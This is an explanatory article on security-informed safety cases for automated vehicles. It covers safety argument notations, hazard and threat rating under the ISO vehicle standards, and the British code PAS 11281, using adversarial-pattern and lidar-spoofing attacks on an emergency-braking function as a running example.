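# Security-informed safety cases and joint safety and security argument patterns

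## Safety cases, vehicle security analysis and attacks on perception

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write one so that others can check their reasoning before anyone's life depends on the system. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) lists military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power as fields that require explicit safety cases. Regulation and standards now call for such an argument for automated vehicles too, as *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out. Within a car company, function developers, managers and safety engineers write the safety case. Its outside readers are certification agencies and type-approval authorities, the bodies that decide whether a vehicle model may go on sale. Loba and colleagues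 observe that the company's staff have a good deal of unwritten knowledge that the auditors lack, and that much of the work is writing it down.

An assurance case may argue for any property of a system. A safety case is one type, and a security case, which argues that a system protects its data and functions against attackers, is another. For a long time safety and security engineers worked separately, with different standards and habits. A security-informed safety case brings the two fields together. It still argues that a system is safe, but its claims, arguments and evidence take account of deliberate attack.

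One example is a car with automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. A camera films the road ahead, and an object detector, a machine-learning model trained on many labelled images, marks the pedestrians and vehicles in each frame. A lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Braking logic combines the detections and distances to decide whether to stop the car. The driver controls everything else.

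### Writing the argument down

Engineers usually draw a safety argument as a diagram. The University of York developed one common notation, the goal structuring notation (GSN), in the early 1990s. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) in England. GSN has six main elements. A goal is a claim, written as a full proposition. A strategy describes the reasoning that connects a goal to its sub-goals, and a solution refers to evidence, such as a test report. Context defines the scope within which a claim holds. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and a justification gives the reason for a choice.

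Two types of arrow join these elements. "SupportedBy" leads from a goal to whatever supports it, and "InContextOf" attaches context, assumptions and justifications. No chain of arrows may return to its starting point, so a goal cannot support itself.

For the braking function, a small and much simplified GSN argument might run as follows:

- Goal 1: The braking function is acceptably safe on urban roads at up to 60 km/h.
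- Context of Goal 1: the written description of the function, its sensors and the roads it is for.
- Strategy: argue over each hazard that the hazard analysis identified.
- Assumption of the strategy: The hazard analysis identified all credible hazards.
- Justification of the strategy: The analysis followed the procedure in the industry's safety standard.
- Goal 2, supporting Goal 1: The risk from failing to brake for a pedestrian is acceptably low.
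- Solution for Goal 2: results of detector tests and test-track runs with pedestrian dummies.
- Goal 3, supporting Goal 1: The risk from braking without cause is acceptably low.
- Solution for Goal 3: record of false alarms in road trials.

The argument depends on the assumption as much as on the evidence. The assumption applies to everything beneath the strategy, and if the analysts overlooked a hazard, Goals 2 and 3 can both be true while Goal 1 is false. A GSN diagram makes the author's reasoning visible enough for a reader to challenge, but SCSC warns that putting an argument into GSN does not establish its truth.

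The other common notation, CAE, has three main elements: claims, arguments and evidence. Both notations draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who held that evidence supports a claim only through a "warrant", a reason why the evidence bears on the claim. In CAE the warrant has its own box, the argument. Goals 1 to 3 become claims, the strategy becomes an argument and the test results become evidence. CAE also requires a further argument between the detector tests and the claim about pedestrians, explaining why good results in the tests predict good results on the road. The GSN version above doesn't require this explanation, because an arrow runs directly from the goal to the test results.

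Real cases are much larger. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the learned pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that uses a camera and a radar and runs in a simulator. They kept the driving conditions as simple as they could and still had to produce 34 artefacts, including requirements, data sets, test results and argument diagrams. The requirements include numerical limits on acceptable errors. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and may raise false alarms in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres.

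### Hazards and their ratings

A hazard is a potential source of harm. In a workshop, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards of SMIRK. The car could miss a pedestrian and fail to brake, or it could brake hard when it should not, which is called "ghost braking". Goals 2 and 3 above address these hazards.

Carmakers rate hazards using hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a procedure from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The procedure is in the part of the standard on the concept phase, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). Analysts combine each possible malfunction with driving situations and grade each resulting hazardous event on three scales, which the US road-safety regulator NHTSA sets out in a study of lane-centring systems. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4,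 grades how likely the car is to be in the situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3 (the worst), grades how well the driver or other people can avert the harm.

A table in the standard turns the three grades into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Higher levels have stricter requirements for design and testing. An event below level A gets the label QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary quality processes suffice. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) reproduces the table by adding the three numbers. A sum S + E + C of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, gives no ASIL.

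A missed pedestrian is rated S3 for severity because a car that hits a pedestrian can kill. For exposure, *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, includes a rule of thumb that puts urban roads at E4. Borg and colleagues judged controllability to be high, since the driver can still brake, and that corresponds to C1. The sum is 8, which gives ASIL B. Ghost braking can also be fatal, for example when a following car runs into the back of the braking one, and Borg and colleagues thought the driver would have no chance to counteract it. With S3, E4 and C3, the sum is 10, which gives ASIL D. Ghost braking rates higher than a missed pedestrian because the driver is less able to prevent the harm.

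These ratings depend heavily on how the analyst describes the situation. In NHTSA's study, E4 means more than 10% of operating time, which fits "driving on an urban road". A pedestrian stepping out within braking distance is far rarer. An analyst who described the situation that way might argue for E2, which would lower the sum for the missed pedestrian to 6, too low for an ASIL. Assumptions about the driver matter just as much. In the same study, an unexpected loss of lane centring rates ASIL B if the driver is paying attention and ASIL D if not.

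Each rated hazard leads to a safety goal, a top-level requirement that inherits the hazard's ASIL. For ghost braking, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states the goal as avoiding unnecessary braking above comfort level in a given scenario, followed by the ASIL.

### What the three vehicle standards cover

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable or a corrupted memory cell. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* excludes nominal performance from the standard's scope. The 2018 edition is still current, but on 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on drafts of new editions of at least Parts 8 and 10.

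A detector can also miss a pedestrian in low sun when every component is working correctly. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which arise from performance limits and gaps in the specification rather than from faults. The first edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), remains current, and a working draft of the second has been under study at ISO since July 2026. The standard expressly excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope. Borg and colleagues followed it on this point, so their complete, published safety case for a pedestrian detector does not discuss security.

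ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), addresses attacks on vehicles. It sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, from concept to decommissioning, and prescribes no particular technology. The first edition is still in force. In *Roadmap and development status*, Krzeszewski (2025), speaking as a co-convener of the working group, expected development of the second edition to begin in 2026 and take three years or more.

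### Threats, assets and attack paths

Security engineers use their own terms for much the same work. A threat is something an attacker might do to a system, and a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the attacker do it. An asset is something whose loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could cause damage, such as a cryptographic key, a control unit or a message on the car's internal network. An attack path is the sequence of actions an attacker takes to carry out a threat.

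*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) works through the headlamp example that ISO/SAE 21434 uses to illustrate its terms. The asset is the message that controls the headlamp switch, and the property at risk is its integrity. The damage scenario, the standard's term for the bad outcome, is that the car hits a tree because its lights went out at night. In the threat scenario, an attacker forges the message. The attack path runs from the car's Bluetooth connection through several control units to the switch.

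Analysts rate such attacks using threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). As *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) summarises it, they grade the impact of the damage and the feasibility of each attack path, then combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. For harm to people, TARA takes its impact criteria from ISO 26262, so it rates severity in the same terms as HARA. For likelihood, HARA uses exposure, which is the chance that the car is in a bad situation when something goes wrong, whereas TARA uses attack feasibility, which is how easily somebody could make it go wrong on purpose.

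### How an attacker differs from an accident

Bloomfield and colleagues say that considering security leaves the hazards in a safety case unchanged, but may change the judgement of how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident, because the threat model is no longer benevolent. A car failing to brake is the same hazard whether a loose cable or a saboteur causes it. But a saboteur can time the failure for when a pedestrian is in front of the car, which can make an accident more likely than if a cable came loose at random.

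Let f(s) be how often the car meets situation s in a year, and q(s) the probability that the braking function fails there. The expected number of failures per year is the sum of f(s) × q(s) over all situations. Safety engineers can accept a high q(s) in a situation if f(s) is tiny, and the exposure grade in HARA reflects this reasoning. But an attacker who chooses the time and place can seek out such a situation or create it at a busy crossing, so f(s) no longer depends on traffic alone. Likewise, a test miss rate of 7% describes pedestrians who resemble those in the test data and puts no limit on the miss rate for a pedestrian whose appearance somebody has designed to defeat the detector.

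Attackers can also cause several failures at once. Suppose a camera and a lidar each fail to register a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters, for unrelated reasons. Both then fail together once in a million encounters, and a safety case can use that figure. The figure does not apply to someone who sets out to defeat both sensors, because the failures are then no longer unrelated. The attacker needs only the effort of two attacks, perhaps less if one method works on both sensors. Protection against random faults can fall short for a similar reason. Lockstep microcontrollers run the same computation twice and compare the results, which is a sensible defence against chance errors. Breier and Hou report that researchers have nevertheless succeeded with fault-injection attacks, in which the attacker disturbs a chip's operation from outside, on lockstep microcontrollers certified to ASIL D.

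Attackers also learn from one another. Breier and Hou describe a first attacker who needs weeks or months to work out a hardware attack, and a follower who needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. On the example scale in ISO/SAE 21434, an attack scores 17 points for time if it takes up to six months and 4 points if it takes up to one month. The "medium" feasibility band is six points wide, so a single publication can change the rating of an unmodified car, though not the failure rates of its components.

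None of this makes an attack probable. An attacker needs equipment, skill, access and a motive, and most cars will presumably never be attacked. These factors are hard to use in a safety case because they differ in kind from a failure rate, and there is no obvious way to combine them with one.

### Two attacks on the braking function

In attack A, somebody puts a printed pattern where the camera will see it together with a pedestrian, and the object detector fails to mark the pedestrian. The pattern is an adversarial input, an object or signal designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The camera captures the scene accurately, including the pattern, and the error arises in the model. If the car then does not brake, the result is the missed pedestrian, and Goal 2 of the small argument fails.

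In Attack B, an attacker aims laser pulses at the lidar so that it reports an obstacle on an empty road. This is sensor spoofing, which means sending a sensor false physical signals so that it reports something untrue. The measurement is already wrong when it leaves the sensor, and the software that processes it may work exactly as designed. If the car brakes, this is ghost braking, the higher-rated hazard in the example above, and Goal 3 fails.

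Neither attack requires breaking into the car's systems, whereas the headlamp attacker had to get through a Bluetooth connection and several control units to forge a message. The pattern and the laser pulses reach the sensors as light, which the sensors are designed to receive, without damaging any component or changing any software. Whether either attack causes its hazard depends on the braking logic. If the car brakes only when the camera and lidar agree, attack A is enough to prevent braking, but attack B alone cannot trigger it. If a report from either sensor is enough, attack B stops the car, but under attack A the lidar may still detect the pedestrian and trigger braking.

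## How a safety case changes when attacks are considered

Many systems that attackers might target already have a safety case. The method that Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2013 builds on that case. Analysts first write it out as claims, arguments and evidence, then work out what an attacker could do to each part. Claims may need new wording, arguments extra steps, and evidence different handling. Next, analysts look for security controls, such as access restrictions or digital signatures, that could support the revised claims. Finally, they check how those controls would affect the design. A control can undermine a claim that was sound before, so they repeat the process.

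### A device before and after

The worked example from 2013 is an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. Its top claim is that the device, once deployed, delivers its service properly. Two claims support it, one about the present and one about the future. The claim about the present rests on claims about the device's configuration and its users' training, and below those, on claims about the supply chain. Assessors usually evaluate one specimen and the hospital buys another, so the case needs a claim that the two are equivalent. The lowest claims are about the specimen, including its safety properties and known vulnerabilities.

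Safety cases often leave their assumptions about threats unstated. The top level of the revised case has to describe who might attack, what resources they might have, and which protections lie outside the device. It also includes two new claims. One covers confidentiality, because a control algorithm may be worth stealing and product details can help someone prepare an attack. The other is that the device does not help anyone attack it or other systems.

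Lower in the safety case, many claims keep their wording but need different support. For example, the claim that the device is properly configured needs independent checks of the settings and limits on who can access the configuration tools. The claim about equivalent devices becomes harder to defend because the supplier must now rule out deliberate alterations as well as accidental differences.

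Bloomfield and colleagues find controls in a catalogue from NIST, the US standards institute. For the configuration claim, they select account management, separation of duties and restrictions on changes, among others. Matching claims to controls supports the argument and helps to show compliance with security standards. It helps little with the braking function, because the selected controls all concern access to a device or how people set it up and change it, and attacks A and B depend on neither.

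Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of a security-informed safety case has to address security explicitly, based on the number of new or heavily affected claims in their diagram. They devised the diagram themselves and it has only about twenty claims, so it is a better guide to which parts of a safety case change than to how much work the changes involve.

### Suppliers, ageing defences and suspect evidence

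In 2017 Bloomfield and colleagues took the same approach to smart devices in nuclear power stations. These are instruments, such as radiation monitors and turbine governors, with a built-in microprocessor that the buyer can configure but not reprogram. The study discusses such devices in general rather than assessing a particular one, so its changes are proposals, though they are more concrete than those of 2013.

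British assessors of these devices already audit the supplier's processes and premises. When they consider attacks, they also have to ask whether the device delivered to the plant is as trustworthy as the one they assessed. The study suggests anonymous or partly random purchasing, so that suppliers do not know where their devices will go. Assessors could also examine the delivered devices, and a digital signature could help to show that nobody had replaced the code in transit. A learned detector has a longer supply chain. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) adds training data, open-source machine-learning systems and complex tool chains to the things whose origin matters. An attacker who can tamper with the training images may not need physical access to the car.

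The evidence in a safety case can weaken over time because attackers improve while the installed device stays the same. The nuclear study gives the example of cryptographic hash functions, which produce short fingerprints of data that reveal tampering, and which have become weaker over the years. A plant may keep its equipment for decades. The study cites a design principle that a system's security should not depend on anything that is hard to change. This principle is difficult to apply to safety equipment because each software patch brings its own safety risk, and justifying a change may take too long to keep up with the discovery of vulnerabilities. Similarly, a test of a car's braking function against the adversarial patterns known this year is weaker evidence about next year's patterns.

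The change to evidence is perhaps the most far-reaching, because every other part of the case depends on the evidence. Safety standards already require engineers to justify their trust in software tools, mainly because tools contain mistakes. An attacker could also make a tool insert malicious code, and someone could deliberately omit a finding from a report. The nuclear study therefore calls for an explicit claim that the evidence is trustworthy. Analysts may divide this claim by the organisation that supplies the evidence. In the braking argument, the claim would sit beneath the detector's test results.

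The assessment also needs to be kept confidential, because knowing which techniques the assessors used can help a capable attacker. But a safety case exists so that outsiders can check it. The nuclear study calls for personnel security and careful handling of information, but does not explain how to reconcile confidentiality with outside checking.

### Layers of argument

These additions can make a case too large to follow. *Investigation into a Layered Approach to Architecting Security-Informed Safety Cases* (Netkachova, Müller and colleagues, 2015) divides the case into three layers. The top layer, L0, covers policy and requirements, L1 covers the architecture, and L2 covers the implementation. The paper applies this structure to an aircraft security gateway, which filters data between two groups of applications with different security levels. The gateway runs on PikeOS, an operating system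 that keeps programs in separate partitions and lets them communicate only through configured channels.

They follow one requirement through all three layers:

- **L0:** A system-wide policy controls all communication between groups with different security levels.
- **L1:** All such communication goes through the gateway. The analysis found that this depends on PikeOS as well as on the gateway's own software.
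- **L2:** The configuration file contains no channel that bypasses the gateway, PikeOS enforces the file correctly, and nobody has altered the finished software image.

The claims at L2 are specific enough to check. Engineers can check the last one by verifying a signature and a hash before the software runs.

Netkachova and colleagues found that analysing the architecture alone was not enough. In an emergency, for example, pilots may need a message that the security policy would normally block, and such a policy conflict has to go back to L0. They did not establish that the claims are complete and together support the top claim, which would require a more formal model. An earlier version of the study, *Security-Informed Safety Case Approach to Analysing MILS Systems* (Netkachova, Müller and colleagues, 2015), adds that some properties belong to the system as a whole and that others appear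 only during implementation. Analysts therefore cannot simply finish one layer and move down to the next.

For the braking function, L0 would state which attacks the car must withstand, and L1 would specify whether the camera, the lidar or both must report an obstacle before the car brakes. L2 is harder because, although an engineer can read a configuration file to confirm that it contains no forbidden channel, nobody can read an object detector's learned parameters and confirm that no printed pattern will hide a pedestrian.

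### The seven-step risk assessment

A layered argument still needs a list of attacks to argue about. The 2013 paper included an eight-step risk assessment for this purpose. TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on autonomous road vehicles, published a version with seven steps in 2020:

1. **Establish context and scope.** Analysts describe the system, its services, assets and surroundings. They agree on the scope, identify the stakeholders and note which decisions the assessment should support.
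2. **Configure the assessment.** They collect existing analyses, including any safety case, and define threat sources, threat scenarios and risk criteria. They also adjust their models of the system to a suitable level of detail.
3. **Analyse policy interactions.** They look for conflicts between safety requirements and security policies, resolve them and document the decisions.
4. **Carry out a preliminary risk analysis.** Working from the architecture, they identify hazards, consequences, vulnerabilities and causes, together with the protections already in the design. They record doubts and missing evidence.
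5. **Identify specific attack scenarios.** They refine the preliminary results, concentrating on large consequences and on differences from the existing system.
6. **Carry out a focused risk analysis.** They rank the scenarios by the capabilities an attacker would need and by the possible consequences.
7. **Finalise the assessment.** They review the defences as a whole, examine how far uncertainty affects the results and reconsider the assumptions about threats. They then identify any further controls.

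The second step combines two of the earlier steps, and the third step is new. Reporting the results is no longer a separate step.

The TIGARS team applied the fourth step to a golf cart they had converted into a self-driving taxi for private land. It had a camera, a lidar and a learned object detector, much like the car in the running example. Bloomfield and colleagues assumed a sophisticated attacker with expert knowledge, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise attacking it. One entry in their hazard log concerns a camera that delivers no image. A hardware failure or tampering with the lens could cause this, and either may lead the cart to make an unnecessary emergency stop. They recommended automatic checks that the camera feed is live and the image quality is good.

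In this example, one entry and one remedy cover both an accident and an attack. The remedy would not help against attack A, in which the feed is live and the image is clear. The example also does not test the later steps, in which analysts decide which attacks matter most.

### The McMaster proposal

In 2018, Chowdhury, Lesiuta and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada published a related method in *Safe and Secure Automotive Over-The-Air Updates*. The paper presents a template for arguing that a car stays safe and secure when its maker updates the software remotely. Six claims support the top one, covering the requirements, the implementation, maintenance, operation within the stated assumptions, configuration management and change management. Under the maintenance claim, safety and security have separate branches of equal rank. The template's criteria for acceptable evidence led the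 team to find a weakness in a sample implementation of Uptane, an open-source design for secure vehicle updates.

The group later doubted that safety and security should have equal rank. In 2023, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues pointed out in *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* that malicious acts can bypass measures that work against accidents. They proposed using the safety argument to find where this happens. Engineers write the safety case first. Then, starting at the top, they mark every assumption, claim and item of evidence that malicious intent could invalidate, and follow the marked branches down until they can see what is missing.

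Bandur and colleagues use a takeaway coffee cup as their worked example because it contains no software. The safety case assumes that the cup contains no toxic material, which may be false if somebody wants to poison customers. For storage, the original case has three claims: the cups stay clear of moisture, pressure and toxic substances, the packages carry instructions, and somebody checks the store weekly. They add three more about restricting access, vetting the people who have it and protecting packages from tampering. They then rewrite the six claims as four, so that one claim about the storage area, for instance, covers both accidents and malice. They prefer this to keeping the security claims separate, which would duplicate material and make it harder to see how safety and security affect each other.

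For software updates, the method would start from the safety claim about maintenance. At a dealership, a trained technician helps confirm that an update has worked. A remote update is installed without the technician, and an attacker may also forge it. Engineers would mark the nodes that rely on the update's origin and correct installation, then reword them to cover both faulty and forged updates.

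Both the McMaster method and the 2013 CAE method start with an existing safety case and re-examine its assumptions. The CAE method also adds new top-level claims, such as the one about confidentiality, and a separate risk assessment that considers attackers. The McMaster method covers only safety and finds attacks by examining what is already in the case. This probably makes it quicker, but it can miss an attack that involves nothing the original engineers wrote down. Bandur and colleagues say that it is not a full security analysis and that it works better when the original case states its assumptions clearly. They also exclude parts of a case that only apply a safety process, such as a hazard analysis that considers safety alone. The braking argument depends on such an analysis, so it also needs the CAE method's risk assessment.

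### The braking argument revised

Using both methods, the small argument for the braking function might change as follows.

| Node | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The function is acceptably safe on urban roads at up to 60 km/h. | Unchanged |
| Context | Description of the function, its sensors and the roads | Also describes the attackers considered, including people who can place objects in view or aim light at the sensors |
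| Strategy | Argue over each hazard | Argue over each hazard, covering accidental and deliberate causes |
| Assumption | The hazard analysis identified all credible hazards. | Replaced by Goal 4: The analyses identified all credible hazards and their credible causes, including attacks. |
| Justification | The analysis followed the safety standard. | Also cites the seven-step assessment for attacks |
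| Goal 2: missed pedestrian | Detector tests and test-track runs | Adds tests with patterns designed to defeat the detector (attack A) |
| Goal 3: braking without cause | Record of false alarms in road trials | Adds tests of the lidar and braking logic with false laser signals (attack B) |
| Goal 5 | None | The function stays acceptably safe as attacks and software change. |
| Goal 6 | None | The evidence is genuine and applies to the cars on sale. |

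The two hazards are the same as before, but the original justification no longer suffices, because following the safety standards gives no reason to believe that the analysts found the deliberate causes. Once the assumption becomes Goal 4, the engineers must support it. One way is to use a pattern from Bandur and colleagues, in which an independent team of experts searches for anything the first team missed. If the experts find nothing, that gives some support for the goal, but how much depends on how hard they looked and what they knew.

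The old evidence for Goals 2 and 3 remains valid for ordinary driving. It is very weak evidence of safety under attack, since presumably nobody tried to deceive the car during its road trials. Until engineers carry out the new tests, the evidence supports both goals only against accidents.

A remedy for one attack can also weaken the defence against the other. If the car braked only when the camera and the lidar agreed, this would support Goal 3 against attack B but undermine Goal 2, both against attack A and against an ordinary miss by either sensor. The engineers would have to go back to Goal 2 and test the new logic. The final step of the 2013 method requires this kind of repetition.

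### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

This slogan, the subtitle of the 2013 paper, is too strong if taken literally. A car whose entertainment system leaks the owner's contacts is insecure but may still brake properly. Chowdhury and colleagues leave identity theft and financial loss out of their argument because these have no immediate implications for functional safety.

In a 2016 article on the same theme, Bloomfield and colleagues made the more careful claim that a safety case is "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider security. An unexamined weakness may never cause an accident, but until somebody examines it, the claim that the system is safe lacks support. Read this way, the slogan means that engineers must look for attacks that could cause harm, not that every security flaw is a safety flaw.

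Zhao (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, which discusses the Chinese word *anquan*, meaning either safety or security. Zhao argues that a security problem may defeat a safety argument, but that the two concepts remain different. In Zhao's example, a safety case includes the claim that an automated vehicle has a mitigation for every identified hazard. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on software updates and installs an update that changes the perception thresholds. The attack is a defeater, a reason to doubt the safety claim. If reviewers call it simply an *anquan* problem, they may ask only whether the hazard analysis was thorough, and never request a threat model or evidence about the signature check.

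The slogan also fails in reverse, because a car that is secure against every attacker can still miss a pedestrian in low sun. Safety measures can also make an attack easier. According to the 2016 article, many railway and power systems stop when something goes wrong, which makes it relatively easy for an attacker to put them out of service. Attack B exploits the same tendency in a car that brakes whenever it detects an obstacle.

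An attack that works in a demonstration may not work on the real system. In 2013 the security researcher Hugo Teso used a flight simulator to argue that an attacker could take over an aircraft with an Android phone. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the simulated conditions were unrealistic and that the attack would not work on certified flight systems, but their short article does not include the detailed analysis behind this. They say safety claims also need convincing evidence that any model used is realistic. If a pattern defeats the detector on a desktop computer, engineers still have to find out whether the car would fail to brake on a street, and they have to do the same if every pattern fails in simulation.

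## The British code of practice PAS 11281

In December 2018 the British Standards Institution (BSI) published PAS 11281, *Connected automotive ecosystems*, a code of practice for the car industry on how attacks affect safety. Its four technical authors were all from the London consultancy Adelard, and two of them, Robin Bloomfield and Robert Stroud, had co-written the 2013 paper on security-informed safety cases. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a sponsored, fast-track document that is not a British Standard. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government security body, sponsored this one.

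The code covers security risks that could compromise safety anywhere in road transport, whether in vehicles, roadside equipment, repair shops, digital services or the links between them. It does not cover privacy or theft. Its recommendations use the word "should", and a company that claims compliance must be able to justify any departure from them.

### From a top-level claim to recommendations

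Work on PAS 11281 started, much as a safety case would, with the claim that people can have justified confidence that security issues pose no unacceptable risk to the safety and resilience of this whole network of vehicles and services. Linked sub-claims were developed using claims, arguments and evidence (CAE) and supported with a set of principles, from which the recommendations were derived. The work also built upwards from existing guidance. Documents from six bodies, including the UK Department for Transport, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the British nuclear regulator, were compared to check that the code's own list covered the common themes.

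A claim about justified confidence needs evidence as well as a secure product. A carmaker might have a braking function that resists every attack and still be unable to show that it does, which probably explains why so much of the code concerns records, reviews and independent scrutiny. But the code does not include the network of sub-claims, so a reader who wonders why a recommendation is there, or whether one is missing, cannot trace the reasoning back to the top-level claim, although CAE is meant to make such reasoning visible.

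### The six groups of recommendations

The recommendations fill clauses 3 to 8 of the code:

- Clause 3, policy, organisation and culture: accountability for security-informed safety should reach the board. The company should also work out how far its judgement of tolerable risk depends on assumptions about how common attackers are, what they can do and what they want.
- Clause 4, development: the risk assessment should cover at least four classes of attack, namely technical attacks such as hacking, manipulation of people, tampering in the supply chain, and physical attacks such as destroying equipment.
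- Clause 5, maintaining defences: nobody should apply a software update without verifying its authenticity and integrity. The company should review its assurance cases every year, and more often where threats change quickly.
- Clause 6, incidents: staff should assess a detected event within 24 hours. They should also examine failure reports, such as those from warranty repairs, for signs of an attack.
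- Clause 7, design: the system should detect failures, withstand the loss of a component and treat outside data with caution.
- Clause 8, the wider world: a company that finds a vulnerability in somebody else's product should responsibly disclose it to them.

Clause 4.5 calls for a security-informed safety case, though it uses the general term "assurance case". Any safety-relevant product should have one that takes security threats into account, from conception to decommissioning. If the product depends on parts from other firms, the company should obtain assurance material from them and integrate it into its own case. For the braking function, that would include material on the lidar and probably the object detector.

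Attacks A and B fit awkwardly into the four classes of attack. Putting up a printed pattern is a physical act, but it destroys no equipment. Aiming laser pulses at a lidar is technical, but it isn't hacking in the usual sense. Analysts may add classes, but they have to come up with these themselves. The recommendation on failure reports is more useful here. If owners bring in cars that braked for no reason and the workshop finds no fault, someone should at least ask whether attack B could be the cause.

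### Defence in depth, failure and external data

Under clause 7.5, safety should not rely on the correct operation of any single component or subsystem. For example, a car might determine its speed from more than one source. Designers should also divide computer networks into segments, and an attacker who compromises a component with no safety role should not be able to use it to reach one with a safety role. Segmentation does not protect against attacks A and B, which do not involve the network, so the relevant advice for those attacks is to avoid relying on a single component.

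That advice is hard to follow with two sensors, because one of the car's two hazards still depends on a single sensor whether the car brakes on one report or waits for two. A third sensor and a two-out-of-three vote would end the dependence on any single sensor, though an attacker could still defeat the vote by deceiving two. The code lets a company omit a measure that is out of proportion to its benefit if the company records its reasons, and a company might well omit the third sensor because of its price.

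Clause 7.4 covers behaviour on failure. The system should detect failures and unusual behaviour that might indicate a compromise, respond in proportion, report the problem to the operator and keep a record. The response might be a request for maintenance, a fall-back mode or a transition to a "minimal risk state". In attack A, the detector's output looks like that of an ordinary road with nobody on it, so the only sign of trouble may be a conflicting lidar reading. In attack B, the obvious minimal risk state is a stationary car, which is what the attacker wants. To respond in proportion, the system would have to weigh the danger of a sudden stop against the chance that the obstacle is real.

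Adelard points to TIGARS, the project with the self-driving golf cart, as an example of how to apply the code. The team's recommended camera checks for the cart show how clause 7.4 can be applied to a real vehicle. However, TIGARS was an easy test of the code because Adelard had written the recommendations itself and the vehicle was a prototype for private land. A carmaker interpreting the same clauses without Adelard's help, across a long supply chain, may find them harder to use.

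Clause 7.11 covers external services and devices, such as satellite navigation. The car should verify that their data is intact, valid and authentic, and how far it relies on the data should depend on the source and on what could go wrong. The code's example is accepting safety-critical data only from two independent sources. The same reasoning applies to a camera or lidar that is a permanent part of the car, although the clause does not count it as an external device. Authenticity is harder to verify for these sensors because light from a pedestrian, unlike a message from a map server, cannot carry a digital signature. The car can only check whether the measurement is plausible and whether another sensor confirms it.

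The clause also has an exception that is relevant to attack B. The car should not base a safety-related decision on external information unless it trusts the source, can verify the information or would run an unacceptable risk by ignoring it. Emergency braking clearly meets the last condition, because a car that ignores an unconfirmed obstacle may kill someone. If the exception were applied to sensors, it would permit braking for an obstacle that only the lidar reports.

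### Incredible hazards and levels of attacker

The code's annex on risk assessment starts from the usual safety engineering model, in which a fault inside the system leads to a hazard at its boundary, and the hazard leads to an accident if something triggers it. Attackers add another route to the same hazard, in which a threat exploits a vulnerability and compromises the system. Like the 2013 paper, the annex holds that security issues typically change how likely hazards are rather than which hazards exist. It adds that a hazard engineers had dismissed as incredible can become plausible because of security issues.

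The annex warns that engineers can no longer count on redundant components failing independently if all of them are open to attack. An analysis of the braking function that had left out the simultaneous failure of camera and lidar would therefore have to include it.

Nobody can give a dependable frequency for attacks that have yet to be invented. The annex therefore suggests designing a system to withstand attackers up to a stated level of capability. It takes the levels from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which grades attackers from 1 to 5:

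- Level 5, "formidable": for example, a hostile state. It can spend several person-years on one system, develop its own attacks, cultivate insiders over a long period and coordinate several groups of attackers.
- Level 4, "significant": for example, a well-organised criminal or terrorist group. It can spend several person-weeks, use every publicly available attack tool and influence insiders for a particular attack.
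- Levels 1 to 3: attackers with fewer resources and less skill, typically a novice or a skilled hacker working alone.

A company could estimate the risk from attackers up to, say, level 3, and rely on resilience and incident management against anyone stronger. This would help with the revised braking argument, where the context has to describe the attackers considered. The claim "acceptably safe against attackers up to level 3" is specific enough for a reader to examine, unlike "acceptably safe against attack". The annex does not specify which level to choose. It lists motivation as another factor in the risk, and notes that stronger attackers are harder to defend against but rarer.

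The scale works less well for attack A, because it grades people by the effort they can put into penetrating a system. A skilled person may need weeks to design a pattern that hides a pedestrian, but a novice can print one that somebody else has published. The annex allows for this in general terms by treating the release of a tool that brings an attack within reach of less capable people as a reason to update the risk estimate. A safety case that relied on a capability level would need the same update, perhaps long before its yearly review.

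### How attacks alter severity, exposure and controllability

Another annex, on systems built from components, includes a table of how attacks can affect the three factors that determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). For severity, it lists harm across a fleet and simultaneous failures, such as a car accelerating by itself when its brakes fail. For exposure, it lists hidden compromises, more frequent component failures, and situations that become credible because of multiple failures or misinformation. For controllability, it lists drivers distracted by the infotainment system or confused by a flood of alarms.

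The table contains examples rather than new grades. They would change the ratings for the braking function as follows, using the most pessimistic reading of each factor. The figures for the missed pedestrian start from the narrow description of the situation, in which a pedestrian steps out within braking distance.

| Factor | Missed pedestrian, before | Missed pedestrian, under attack | Ghost braking, before | Ghost braking, under attack |
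|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 | S3 | S3 |
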